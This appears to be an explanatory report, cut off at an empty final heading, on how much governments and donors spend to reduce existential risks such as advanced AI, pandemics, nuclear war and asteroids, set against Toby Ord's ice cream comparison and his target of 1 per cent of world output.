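# Underinvestment in reducing existential risk: how much the world spends, how much it should, and why it spends so little

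## What counts as existential risk spending, and where the ice cream comparison comes from

Existential risk spending is the money that governments, donors and companies spend on preventing human extinction, or any other disaster that would permanently ruin humanity's prospects. The hazards include nuclear war, engineered pandemics, advanced artificial intelligence (AI) outside human control, extreme climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes. Some philosophers and economists think the world spends far too little on them. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, made the best-known version of this argument in 2020, when he observed that humanity spends more each year on ice cream than on reducing these risks.

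Worry about existential risk dates from the atomic bomb. A decade after Hiroshima, Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein warned of "universal death" in a manifesto that Jim Holt recalls in his review of Ord's book for The New York Review of Books. In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues proposed that firestorms in a nuclear war could darken the sky for years and cause worldwide famine. A year later the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He guessed that most people see the biggest difference between peace and the 99 per cent war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was bigger, because killing everyone also prevents every later generation from existing.

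Ord estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about one in six. In the breakdown Holt gives, AI accounts for most of this risk (one in ten), followed by engineered pandemics (one in thirty). Nuclear war and climate change are one in a thousand each, and all natural hazards together are one in ten thousand. These figures are judgements based on the available evidence, since there are no past human extinctions from which to calculate a frequency.

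### The terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term in a 2002 essay. Besides extinction, Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, includes a permanent collapse of civilisation and a lasting dystopia, such as a world state that keeps total power for ever.

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of death or ruin on a world scale from which humanity might still recover. Parfit's 99 per cent war would count if the survivors rebuilt. So would a case the philosopher Peter Singer describes in the Oman Observer's *Will we survive the next 100 years?* (2024), in which warming leaves only Antarctica and the far north habitable, perhaps for millennia, until the planet cools and the survivors' descendants spread out again.

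The two kinds of risk are hard to separate in a budget. A collapse of civilisation would leave the survivors more exposed to the next disaster, as Ord points out in the second chapter of *The Precipice*, so money that prevents a global catastrophe will often lower existential risk too. Even careful writers can mix up categories of risk. Singer's article gives Ord's one in six as the chance of extinction, but Ord's figure is the chance of an existential catastrophe of any kind.

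Gross world product (GWP) is the value of everything the world produces in a year, or the sum of every country's gross domestic product (GDP). The flour in a loaf of bread counts only once, as part of the loaf's price. Longview's *What if the 1% gave 10%?*, a study of what the rich could give away, uses a World Bank estimate of $96.5 trillion for GWP.

A global public good benefits every country, including those that did not help pay for it, and one country's benefit does not reduce the others'. If one government paid to deflect an asteroid, it would save people in every other country too, and could not exclude countries that had refused to contribute.

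The value of a statistical life is the amount that people or governments pay for small cuts in the risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided. If 1,000 people would each pay $10,000 to remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to avoid one expected death. American agencies use values of about that size or larger when they make safety policy, as the economist Charles Jones notes in *Reducing A.I.'s Existential Risk*. Jones calculates that a person should therefore be willing to pay 1 per cent of $10 million, or $100,000, to remove a 1 per cent risk of death. That is more than the roughly $85,000 that the American economy produces per person in a year, though he points out that the $85,000 is a single year's income, while the $100,000 protects all the remaining years of a life.

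The discount rate is the yearly rate at which later costs and benefits get less weight than present ones. At 5 per cent, $1 million of damage a century from now counts as about $7,600 today. At 1 per cent, it counts as about $370,000. Over long periods, the choice of rate can determine the conclusion. If the world produces a constant benefit *v* every year, then at 5 per cent its entire future is worth *v*/0.05, or twenty times next year's benefit. Ord reports this result in his second chapter but rejects it because he thinks discounting is appropriate for money but not for wellbeing. Andrew Leigh, an economist and a minister in the Australian government, makes a similar objection in the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026). He accepts rates of 3 to 5 per cent for streams of income, but points out that a 5 per cent rate applied to lives makes one person today worth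 more than 8 billion people five hundred years from now.

### Targeted and broad spending

Targeted spending is money whose stated purpose is to prevent or survive a global catastrophe. Broad spending is money spent for other reasons that may also lower catastrophic risk, such as funding for public health or general science. Funding for a research group that works on keeping advanced AI under human control is targeted, while funding for a university's biology department is broad.

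A general disease surveillance programme is a borderline case of existential risk spending. It collects laboratory reports and hospital data to catch outbreaks of influenza, measles or food poisoning, but the same network might give the first warning of an engineered pathogen. Leigh lists better biosurveillance among the protections that each government has reason to hope others will pay for.

Estimates of spending on existential risk depend heavily on what is counted. Suppose twenty countries each spend $1 billion a year on disease surveillance, including $10 million on a unit whose stated job is to detect pathogens capable of causing a global catastrophe. An accountant who counts by stated purpose would conclude that the countries spend $200 million a year on catastrophic risk, while one who counts everything that might help would arrive at $20 billion, a hundred times as much for the same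 work.

Both counts are defensible, so a total for existential risk spending means little unless the reader knows how it was counted. The narrow count measures deliberate effort but misses protection that arises as a by-product. The broad count includes that protection, but it also includes money that health ministries would have spent anyway, most of it on diseases that could never threaten civilisation. A better method in principle would weight each programme's spending by the fraction of its benefit that comes from averting a catastrophe, but estimates of that fraction will be about as uncertain as the risk itself. If the fraction is 5 per cent, the twenty programmes contribute $1 billion, and if it is half a per cent, they contribute $100 million.

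### Ord's estimate and his targets

The ice cream comparison comes from the second chapter of Ord's *The Precipice*, and he words it more cautiously than most people who repeat it. Ord writes that an exact figure for world spending on existential risk is hard to establish, but he is confident that humanity spends more every year on ice cream than on making sure that the technologies it develops do not destroy it. The comparison therefore covers only man-made dangers.

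Later versions of the comparison cover more kinds of spending. Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* attributes to Ord a comparison between ice cream and spending on existential risks in general. Ord himself used a broader version at a seminar of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological dangers. Lacey's *NTI Seminar* quotes his opening remark that "we spend less on securing our long-term potential" than on ice cream. Money for finding asteroids counts under the seminar wording but not under the book's.

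Ord took the ice cream figure from the market research firm IMARC Group, which put the world market at $60 billion in 2018, or roughly $8 per person. For existential risk spending, the chapter gives examples rather than a full accounting. The international body that supports the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans germ weapons, had a yearly budget of $1.4 million, about half of what Ord estimated an average McDonald's restaurant costs to run. Work on reducing existential risk from AI received tens of millions of dollars, while billions went into making AI more capable. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), an economic model of the risks of advanced AI, cites Hilton's similar estimate that about $50 million went to reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020.

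Ord seems, then, to have counted by purpose, and his remarks on research in the same chapter support this reading. He writes that scientists had put great effort into studying the mechanisms of climate change but very little into the worst cases, such as warming of more than six degrees, and that since 1991 they had published only two climate-model studies of a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia. Counted by purpose, work on existential risk includes research on such extreme cases but not ordinary climate science.

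The resulting total is less than 0.001 per cent of GWP and, in Holt's paraphrase, "not even a hundredth" of what the world spends on ice cream. Both figures are upper limits. The ice cream limit is the lower one, since a hundredth of $60 billion is $600 million and 0.001 per cent of a $96.5 trillion economy is $965 million. Hilton's figure of $50 million for AI is well below both and leaves room for several hundred million dollars of work on other hazards.

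The comparison is very robust as long as the rule for what counts stays the same. If Holt's ratio is right, Ord could have missed 99% of the spending and the world would still spend more on ice cream. The comparison is less robust to a change of rule. Counted in full, the twenty hypothetical surveillance programmes alone would come to a third of the ice cream market, and public health is only one kind of broad spending.

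The 0.001 per cent figure has been repeated often, but without new evidence. Singer (2024) and Singer, Rakić and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Existential Risks and Other Disasters*, both rely on the 2020 book for it. Both texts also describe it at one point as government spending, although Ord's estimate covers spending from all sources. Even when the figure appears in a recent article, it is an estimate from before the COVID-19 pandemic and the AI boom.

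Ord set two spending targets. The nearer one is to match the ice cream market, which would take at least a hundredfold increase. Holt, who has serious objections to other parts of the book, agreed that this would go far towards protecting humanity's future. The longer-term target is 1 per cent of GWP. For that figure, Singer and colleagues cite the NTI seminar, where, according to Lacey, Ord suggested that the world's commitment "begin with" 1 per cent. Taken literally, that would make 1 per cent a minimum, but Singer treats it as the size of the commitment. He calls it a thousandfold increase and says it would be hard to argue that this is too much.

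The comparison with the ice cream market only gives a sense of scale. People buy ice cream because they like it, so their purchases don't measure what safety is worth. The round figure of 1 per cent also needs its own argument, and Holt observes that Ord never explicitly says how much humanity should be willing to pay in principle.

### What the shares mean in dollars

The World Bank figure of $96.5 trillion is some years old, and output and prices have both risen since. To allow for that growth, the right-hand column of the table uses $120 trillion, which is a round number and not an official estimate.

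| Share of GWP | If GWP is $96.5 trillion | If GWP is $120 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% (Ord's ceiling for 2020) | $965 million | $1.2 billion |
| 0.1% | $96.5 billion | $120 billion |
| 1% (Ord's longer-term target) | $965 billion | $1.2 trillion |

On the older figure, the ice cream market of 2018 comes to about 0.06 per cent of GWP, a little below the middle row. A world that met Ord's ice cream target would therefore still have to multiply its spending by about 16 to reach his target of 1 per cent. For a population of 8 billion, 0.001 per cent of GWP is about 12 cents per person each year, and 1 per cent is about $120. Uncertainty about GWP changes these sums by about a quarter, while the decision whether to count a surveillance programme can change the spending estimate by a factor of a hundred.

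### Three disputes

The argument that the world underinvests in reducing existential risk combines three claims, each of which needs a different kind of evidence. One is about how much the world spends. This is an accounting question, but two people who agree about every budget can still disagree about the total if only one of them counts broad spending.

How much the world should spend is a separate question, which depends on how large the risks are, how much another dollar would reduce them, what a life is worth and how much weight future people should get. A tiny budget does not prove a shortfall, because if money could not lower the risk, the right amount would be zero. People can also agree on current spending but disagree about how to work out the right amount. Holt repeats Ord's spending figure without disputing it and calls the practical proposals "eminently reasonable", but he attacks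 the reasoning behind them. He thinks that giving the distant future its full, undiscounted weight would leave no limit to the sacrifices required of people today.

People also disagree about what explains the gap, if there is one. Leigh points to incentives: people not yet born cannot vote or pay for their own protection, and each country can hope that others will bear the cost. Lacey reports that Ord spoke at the NTI seminar of a failure of imagination, saying that nobody can picture such an event "happening on their watch". Both explanations could be true even if the world spends about the right amount for other reasons, so evidence of bad incentives or poor foresight cannot by itself establish that it spends too little.

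## What governments and international bodies spend

Governments and international bodies spend about $2 billion a year on work targeted at global catastrophes, a little under 0.002 per cent of gross world product (GWP). The total rises to at least $35 billion, or about 0.03 per cent, if it includes programmes that might also help but exist mainly for other reasons. Both totals are rough because governments budget by department, not by catastrophe. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review commissioned by the United Nations, found that governments manage each hazard separately, and that the institutions responsible for a hazard may not realise it could become a global catastrophe.

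| Hazard | Targeted (narrow count) | Share of GWP | With broad spending (wide count) | Share of GWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI | $0.1 billion | 0.0001% | $0.2 billion | 0.0002% |
| Pandemics and biological weapons | $0.7 billion | 0.0006% | $24 billion | 0.02% |
| Nuclear war | $1 billion | 0.0008% | $10 billion | 0.008% |
| Asteroids | $0.34 billion | 0.0003% | $0.36 billion | 0.0003% |
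| Volcanic and food-supply catastrophes | no dedicated budget counted | – | not estimated | – |
| Total | $2.1 billion | 0.002% | $35 billion | 0.03% |

The shares assume a GWP of $120 trillion. Each amount comes from the most recent year with a usable figure, which is fiscal 2026 for American AI and asteroid spending but several years earlier for some other items. The wide count is a minimum because the only national programmes in its biological row are those of the United States.

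### Artificial intelligence

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), is the largest of the government institutes that test advanced AI. It tests leading models before release, advises British and allied officials, and does its own research on making AI safer. Its budget is about £66 million a year, a little under $90 million. It also advertises more than £15 million in grants for outside researchers, though this is not an annual figure. By comparison, DSIT planned to give the country's main public research funder £8.8 billion in 2025/26, more than 130 times the institute's annual budget.

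The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion for fiscal 2026, which ended in September, according to the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which supporters asked for more. Of this, $55 million was for AI research and measurement, including $10 million for CAISI. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill* quotes the instructions that came with the law, under which NIST must spend "no less than" $55 million on AI but may spend only "up to" $10 million on expanding its work through CAISI, the part closest to catastrophic risk.

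CAISI may soon grow. NIST (2026) puts CAISI's current budget at $11.0 million, slightly above the figure in the letter. It reports that the Trump administration requested $28.0 million for CAISI for fiscal 2027, even though the same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte that would establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate appropriations bill. Even at $28 million, CAISI would have about a third of the British institute's budget.

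The European Union's AI Office started in 2024 with about €46.5 million, or just over $50 million. It enforces the EU's AI law, including its rules for the most capable models, but it also promotes AI research and adoption, and only one of its original units dealt specifically with AI safety, so its budget appears only in the table's wide count. Among the smaller institutes, Canada's received C$50 million over five years, or about US$7 million a year. The table leaves out the institutes in Japan, South Korea and Singapore.

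The budgets of the British and Canadian AI institutes and CAISI, their American counterpart, give a narrow figure of about $105 million. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* quotes Ord's estimate that the whole world spent $10–50 million, from all sources, on reducing AI risk in 2020. None of the institutes existed then, and the three governments now spend at least twice as much as the whole world did that year. This comparison slightly overstates the governments' spending on AI risk, because it counts the institutes' whole budgets, which also cover other work. For example, NIST's plans for CAISI's extra money include testing AI for cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats, but also studying Chinese models and promoting American "technological and marketplace dominance".

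### Biological weapons and the McDonald's comparison

The Implementation Support Unit, which Ord compared with a McDonald's, is a small office in Geneva that helps member states run the Biological Weapons Convention. His figures imply that the restaurant cost about $2.8 million a year to run, and the unit still costs less than that.

The United Nations (2010) estimated that the unit would cost $614,200 in 2011. Nearly all of this was for three staff, with $20,000 for travel and $5,000 for equipment. The following year, the United Nations (2011) estimated $1.18 million for a unit of five, but that expansion seems not to have happened. According to BWPP, a civil society group that reports daily on the treaty's meetings, the unit's chief told delegates that it started with three staff and gained a fourth after a review conference in 2022.

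The two estimates come to $205,000–$236,000 per staff member, including travel and equipment. American consumer prices have risen by roughly 45 per cent since then, so a four-person unit should cost about $1.2–1.4 million today. The unit would need eight or nine staff for its cost to reach Ord's figure for the restaurant, and more if the restaurant's costs have risen too.

Ord's comparison with a McDonald's restaurant is safe for the office but only just holds for the convention as a whole. Interpreters, translators and other meeting services were expected to cost another $1.25 million in 2011, which brought the total to about $1.9 million, or $2.75 million at today's prices. That is almost exactly what the restaurant cost in 2020, although one would cost more today.

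Member states pay for the unit through compulsory contributions and must renew its mandate at every review conference. They are now negotiating a larger unit. Delegates have agreed on a draft paragraph about expanding its role but have left the number of new staff blank (CBW Events, 2026). Member states have also struggled to agree on other matters, and at their December 2025 meeting in Geneva they could not adopt a programme of work (United Nations, 2025).

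Some countries also give money voluntarily. *Voluntary contributions support BWC implementation*, from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, describes help for African countries that want to carry out the treaty at home. Canada has promised C$4.5 million for similar work in Africa, Southeast Asia and the Pacific between March 2026 and March 2029, according to the Government of Canada's *Strengthening the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention*. That is almost C$1.5 million a year, or a little over US$1 million, which is close to the estimated cost of the whole support unit. The McDonald's comparison is true, but it leaves out most of what governments spend on preventing biological attacks.

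### Pandemic preparedness

Much larger sums go to two international funds created to deal with epidemics. The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank has hosted since 2022, helps poorer countries detect and contain outbreaks. It awarded about $885 million in its first two rounds of grants, in 2023 and 2024, or about $440 million a year. The World Bank and the World Health Organization had estimated that pandemic preparedness needed an extra $10.5 billion a year in international funding, so the grants covered about 4 per cent of the gap.

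The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) funds the development of vaccines against diseases that could cause epidemics. It sought $3.5 billion for its 2022–2026 programme and announced pledges of about $1.5 billion at a summit in March 2022. The pledges, which include some money from private foundations, average about $300 million a year over the five years. CEPI and the Pandemic Fund together account for nearly all of the $0.7 billion in the biological row's narrow count. The Biological Weapons Convention's support unit is too small to affect that total.

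It is debatable whether even this money is targeted. Both funds exist to prevent pandemics, but many pandemics fall well short of a global catastrophe as researchers usually define it. Sundaram and Mani set the threshold at 10 per cent of the world's population, or about 800 million deaths today, and note that COVID-19 killed between 7 and 20 million. The Pandemic Fund also pays largely for laboratories, trained staff and general disease surveillance. If only money meant specifically for preventing global catastrophes counted as targeted, most of the $0.7 billion would move to the wide count, leaving only a few million dollars in the narrow column of the biological row.

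The United States spends far more at home. In fiscal 2024 Congress gave about $1 billion to BARDA, the federal agency that pays companies to develop drugs and vaccines for emergencies; $825 million to Project BioShield, which buys such products; and $980 million to the national stockpile of medical supplies. These programmes protect Americans against anthrax, smallpox and chemical or radiological attacks as well as pandemics, so they appear in the table's wide count. Moving all $2.8 billion into the narrow count would multiply the biological row by five and more than double the total for all hazards.

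American policy on this work changed sharply in 2025. In May the health department announced about $500 million for a programme to develop vaccines against whole families of viruses, using an older technique based on inactivated virus. In August it said it would wind down 22 projects to develop mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million. The two sums are almost equal, but the government had swapped a technology that is quick to redesign when a new virus appears for a slower one. Whether the country is better or worse prepared depends on which programme would work in an emergency.

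The Council on Strategic Risks, a research institute in Washington, counted roughly $23 billion in 2023 for all American biosecurity, including defence programmes. Adding the two international funds gives the $24 billion in the table. Guesses for all governments run as high as $100 billion, which would be 0.08 per cent of GWP, but most of that money pays for vaccine development, disease surveillance and research on how germs cause illness. Very little goes to preventing the deliberate release of an engineered pathogen.

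### Nuclear war

The best-known estimate of spending on nuclear risk comes from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. It estimated that governments and others probably devote $10 billion a year or more to preventing nuclear war, then lowered this to a "quality-adjusted" $1–10 billion.

80,000 Hours gave two reasons for the adjustment. Much of the money protects one country or gives it an advantage over its rivals, without making nuclear war less likely overall. Much also goes to stopping the spread of nuclear weapons in ways that have little bearing on the most harmful scenarios, in which countries fire hundreds of warheads. If the unadjusted total is $10 billion, the adjusted range counts the average dollar as between 10 cents and a full dollar.

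The unadjusted figure is plausible. The United States alone spent $5.2 billion on nuclear threat reduction in 2008, or about $7.2 billion in 2023 prices, according to *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* In fiscal 2024, Congress gave about $2.6 billion to the Energy Department's non-proliferation programme, which secures nuclear material and helps to detect smuggling. It also gave about $350 million to the Pentagon's Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, which began by helping former Soviet states to dismantle their weapons. Other countries and international inspectors also spend money on this work.

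Some critics think the adjusted figure is too low, while others think it is still too high because the original total probably includes reactor safety and perhaps the upkeep of nuclear arsenals. Such categories can be loose. In one index of peace and security grants, the largest grant listed under nuclear issues paid for storing spent reactor fuel. Counting only offices that work on arms control would give a much smaller number. The State Department's arms control bureau, for example, had a budget of $31.2 million in fiscal 2013.

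Others think the discount is too harsh. More nuclear-armed countries mean more ways for a war to start, stolen uranium or plutonium could be made into a bomb, and a malfunctioning weapon could cause an accident that leads to war. The discount can also make the reasoning circular. People usually ask how much is being spent in order to guess how much good another dollar would do, but a total that discounts programmes judged ineffective already depends on that kind of guess.

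The table uses the bottom of the adjusted range, $1 billion, for the narrow count and the unadjusted $10 billion for the wide one. The $1 billion is the weakest number in the table because it is a weighted sum rather than actual spending, yet it makes up nearly half of the narrow total. The rest of that total, public spending on the other hazards, is about $1.1 billion, or 0.001 per cent of GWP, which happens to match Ord's ceiling for 2020.

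### Asteroids, volcanoes and food

Asteroid defence has the clearest budget of any hazard, because NASA has a budget line called "Planetary Defense". Most of the money currently goes to NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will look for asteroids and comets that could hit the Earth. NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) shows a request of $304.2 million for planetary defence in fiscal 2026, including $266.3 million for the telescope. Congress then gave the telescope $300.0 million, according to *You just saved NASA's budget* (Kiraly, 2026), published by the Planetary Society, which campaigns for space exploration. If the other planetary defence projects received what NASA had requested, the total was about $338 million.

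NASA spent $150 million on near-Earth objects in 2019, so the budget has more than doubled. NASA projects that planetary defence spending will fall by three-quarters, to $81.0 million in fiscal 2028, once it has finished most of its spending on the telescope. This would not be a cut in asteroid defences, because the United States would have a new telescope in operation and the rest of the programme stays at roughly $40 million a year throughout.

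The sum for fiscal 2027 has not been settled. The House appropriations committee proposed $283.7 million for the telescope to keep its launch on schedule, according to the American Geophysical Union (AGU 2026). The table's wide count adds only the $20 million that Congress gave in 2026 to OSIRIS-APEX, a spacecraft travelling to the asteroid Apophis to study it. The White House had wanted to cancel that mission. Including European and Asian asteroid programmes would raise both figures.

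Large volcanic eruptions have no comparable budget line in the table. Sundaram and Mani report Cassidy and Mani's (2022) argument that this hazard may be underfunded because people underestimate it. Cassidy and Mani put the chance of a civilisation-threatening eruption this century as high as one in six. Ord's estimate for volcanoes, one in ten thousand, is much lower because it covers only existential catastrophes, and humanity could recover from an eruption that did terrible damage. But the higher number is the relevant one for a government worried about famine or the collapse of trade, so Ord's estimate is a poor reason for spending almost nothing.

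A volcanic eruption, an asteroid impact or a nuclear war could also block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world. Some governments hold large grain reserves that would feed people for a time. They keep them mainly to steady prices and cover ordinary shortages, so the reserves are broad spending, and their cost is a poor measure of preparation for several years without a normal harvest. The table leaves them out because a reserve of the usual size might make little difference in such a disaster, yet its full cost could easily outweigh every other item in the narrow column.

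### Why the figures can mislead

A common mistake is to read a sum for several years as an annual budget. The Biden administration once asked Congress for $88.2 billion over five years for pandemic preparedness and biodefence. One tally of biosecurity spending treated this as a single year's budget and concluded that the United States supplied about 90 per cent of all government money in the field. After a reader pointed out the error, the American share came to about a quarter. Even that sum was only a request, which Congress could refuse. CEPI's $3.5 billion target likewise covers several years, and reading it as a yearly budget would overstate the annual pledges by a factor of more than ten.

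Requests, appropriations and actual spending can differ widely. For fiscal 2027, for example, the White House proposed cutting NASA's science budget by 46 per cent, according to *The FY 2027 NASA budget request* (Dreier, 2026). It requested $18.8 billion for the whole agency, but in November 2026 a Senate subcommittee proposed $24.9 billion, according to *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027* (Smith, 2026). The House committee had approved $24.4 billion in May, but the full House had not yet passed the bill. The same bill funds the Commerce Department, which includes NIST, so CAISI's increase was also undecided.

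Even after Congress approves a sum, an administration might not spend all of it. Kiraly reports that the White House budget director, Russell Vought, called appropriations a "ceiling, not a floor". Congress responded in the 2026 law by requiring NASA to spend at least the stated amount on each of its science divisions, which gives the asteroid programme some protection. CAISI has no such guarantee, because the words "up to" let NIST spend less than $10 million on it.

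Governments also change how they present their accounts. NASA reorganised its departments and budget in 2026, and the Senate subcommittee said the details had arrived too late for it to use the new structure in its bill. The House Science Committee's *A Review of the President's Budget Request* (2026) noted that nobody could compare the smaller items in the request with the previous year's funding. The request would cut planetary science as a whole by 26 per cent, but the committee could not tell how much of that cut would fall on any one small programme.

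Defence budgets raise a harder problem, because the same money may lower one country's risk and raise another's. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft for fiscal 2027, *Defense, 2027*, set aside $35.6 billion for air and missile defence, more than the wide counts for all the hazards in the table combined. Interceptors could save many American lives in a small nuclear attack. But a rival that feared losing its ability to retaliate might build more missiles, or feel pressure to fire them earlier in a crisis, which could raise the world's total risk. Much of the money would also buy defences against conventional missiles and aircraft, which have little to do with nuclear war.

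The same doubt applies to nuclear weapons, on which governments spent $82.9 billion in 2022, according to the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons. Someone who believes that deterrence has prevented a third world war could call this the world's largest programme to prevent catastrophe, while someone who thinks the arsenals are the main danger would subtract it from the total. The table leaves out both nuclear weapons and missile defence because people dispute whether they raise or lower the total risk. Including both would more than quadruple the wide count, to about $150 billion, which is still only about 0.13 per cent of GWP.

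## What donors and AI companies spend, and the world total

Donors committed about $560 million in 2025 to preventing global catastrophes, and will probably commit between $1.2 billion and $2.4 billion in 2026. Most of the money goes to work on AI. AI companies' safety research adds perhaps $0.3–2 billion. Governments spend another $2.1 billion, counted narrowly, which brings the world total to about $3.6 billion a year, or 0.003 per cent of GWP. That is three times the ceiling Ord gave in 2020, though part of the difference comes from what the total includes.

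### The main donors

The largest donor is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

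Many of these commitments cover several years. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, is to get $68 million over three years. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may not be trustworthy, is to get more than $70 million over two years. If Coefficient paid out every grant in equal parts over two years, its AI payments in 2026 would be half of its 2025 commitments plus half of its 2026 commitments, or about $680 million.

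The figures also depend on what counts as AI safety. Coefficient's totals include security and building the field, such as by training new researchers. Its technical research team made $40 million of grants in 2024 and expected to make more than $130 million in 2025, according to a job advertisement, Open Philanthropy's *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety* (2025). These amounts are about a quarter of the organisation's AI safety total for 2024 and 37 per cent of its total for 2025.

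The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, is far richer but has only begun to give. Its stake in the company was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, making it the largest American charity by assets, according to the New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It gave about $41 million in grants that year. Most of that probably came from a $50 million fund it had launched for community non-profits, so the table below counts none of the $41 million.

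The OpenAI Foundation approved $1 billion of grants in the eight months to December 2026 and had paid out several hundred million dollars of it, according to a Chinese news report (凤凰网, *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构*, 2026). Much of this money is for work unrelated to catastrophic risks. The foundation announced $100 million for research on diseases such as Alzheimer's and more than $125 million for scientific datasets (Mahajan and Trefethen, *Public Data for Health*, 2026). Another $50 million went to 163 charities, arts groups and local news organisations (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026). That leaves at most about $725 million for catastrophic risks, and the true figure must be lower because the foundation also funds work on jobs and the economy.

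The foundation's "AI resilience" programme is a better guide. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba wrote that the programme was finalising more than $130 million in grants. It covers engineered pandemics, cyberattacks and the safety of AI models, but also AI's effects on young people, so even this sum is not all targeted spending. In September 2026 the foundation was still looking for a "founding grantmaker" for model safety, according to its *Program Officer, AI Model Safety*.

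Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors and runs its own funds, directed over $50 million to projects on catastrophic and existential risks in 2025. Its running total for AI since 2018 rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026. Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* raised $20 million in its first nine months but paid out $11.1 million.

Two smaller donors also specialise in these risks. Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, gave about $30 million in 2025, according to EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*. It plans to use up to $100 million in 2026, but that includes investments and work on animal welfare. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), whose main backer is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, allocated $34 million in 2025. About $29 million of this went to AI, $2.6 million to biosecurity, and about $160,000 to work on all other global catastrophes.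 SFF planned to give $20–40 million in 2026.

| Donor ($ million) | 2025 | 2026, low | 2026, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI | 351 | 680 | 1,000 |
| Coefficient Giving, biosecurity | 65 | 110 | 200 |
| Longview | 50 | 180 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 130 | 725 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 30 | 100 |
| SFF | 32 | 20 | 40 |
| Other nuclear donors (a guess) | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Total | about 560 | about 1,200 | about 2,400 |

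The low column spreads Coefficient's grants over two years, while the high column includes its commitments in full. For Longview, the low figure is the increase up to June, and the high figure is twice that.

Adding up every fund's announcements would count some money twice. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals, has received close to half its income from Coefficient in some years. Lightcone Commons, a new fund that planned to give away about $20 million in its first round, gets money from Moskovitz, Tallinn and the Long-Term Future Fund. The table therefore leaves out funds that mainly pass on other donors' money.

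The totals for Coefficient and Longview may still overlap. Direct grants between them add little to the overlap, since those that Open Philanthropy lists to Longview include several between $47,500 and $165,000. But Coefficient also advises dozens of other funders, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, and a donor advised by both organisations could be counted twice. The low column allows for some double counting by including only half a year of Longview's growth.

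Giving for AI safety has grown quickly. Estimates for the whole field were about $9 million in 2017 and $40 million in 2019. DT Next's *Future-proofing* reports an estimate by the software engineer Stephen McAleese that the world spent a little over $100 million on existential risk from AI in 2024. That was probably too low, since Coefficient says it alone committed $168 million that year. McAleese worked from grant databases, which omit unpublished grants, and he may have used a narrower definition. Coefficient's own figures avoid this problem and show its AI commitments growing about sixfold between 2024 and 2026.

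### Biosecurity and nuclear war

Foundations spent roughly $1 billion a year on biosecurity in the early 2020s, if that includes most work on preventing or limiting outbreaks. The Wellcome Trust gave about $370 million, the Gates Foundation about $330 million and the Novo Nordisk Foundation about $110 million. The total also includes about $180 million for the vaccine coalition CEPI, which is already counted among the public budgets. CEPI gets money from some of the same foundations, so the total could count some gifts twice. Without CEPI, it is about $800 million.

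As with government biosecurity budgets, very little of this money was aimed at the worst pandemics. Perhaps 4 per cent, or $40 million a year, paid for work such as better protective equipment, ultraviolet light that disinfects indoor air, and screening synthetic DNA orders to stop anyone from buying the parts of a dangerous virus. These methods matter more for an engineered pandemic because they can work against a germ that nobody has seen before.

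Coefficient alone now spends more than that. It committed $30 million to biosecurity in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and over $150 million in roughly the first eight months of 2026. At that pace it would commit a little over $200 million by the end of the year, about a fifth of what it expects to commit to AI safety.

Donors give much less to work on nuclear war. In 2025 Longview helped launch a $10 million consortium to revive philanthropy in the field. Awards listed by Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation that supports some of the same projects, range from $385,000 to $650,000 and pay for work such as studying how deterrence might be restored after it fails. Coefficient recently gave $160 million, sixteen times the consortium's fund, to a single new AI safety organisation, Resolution. The table includes $30 million a year for other nuclear donors. That figure is a guess, but doubling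 it would hardly change the total.

### AI companies' own safety work

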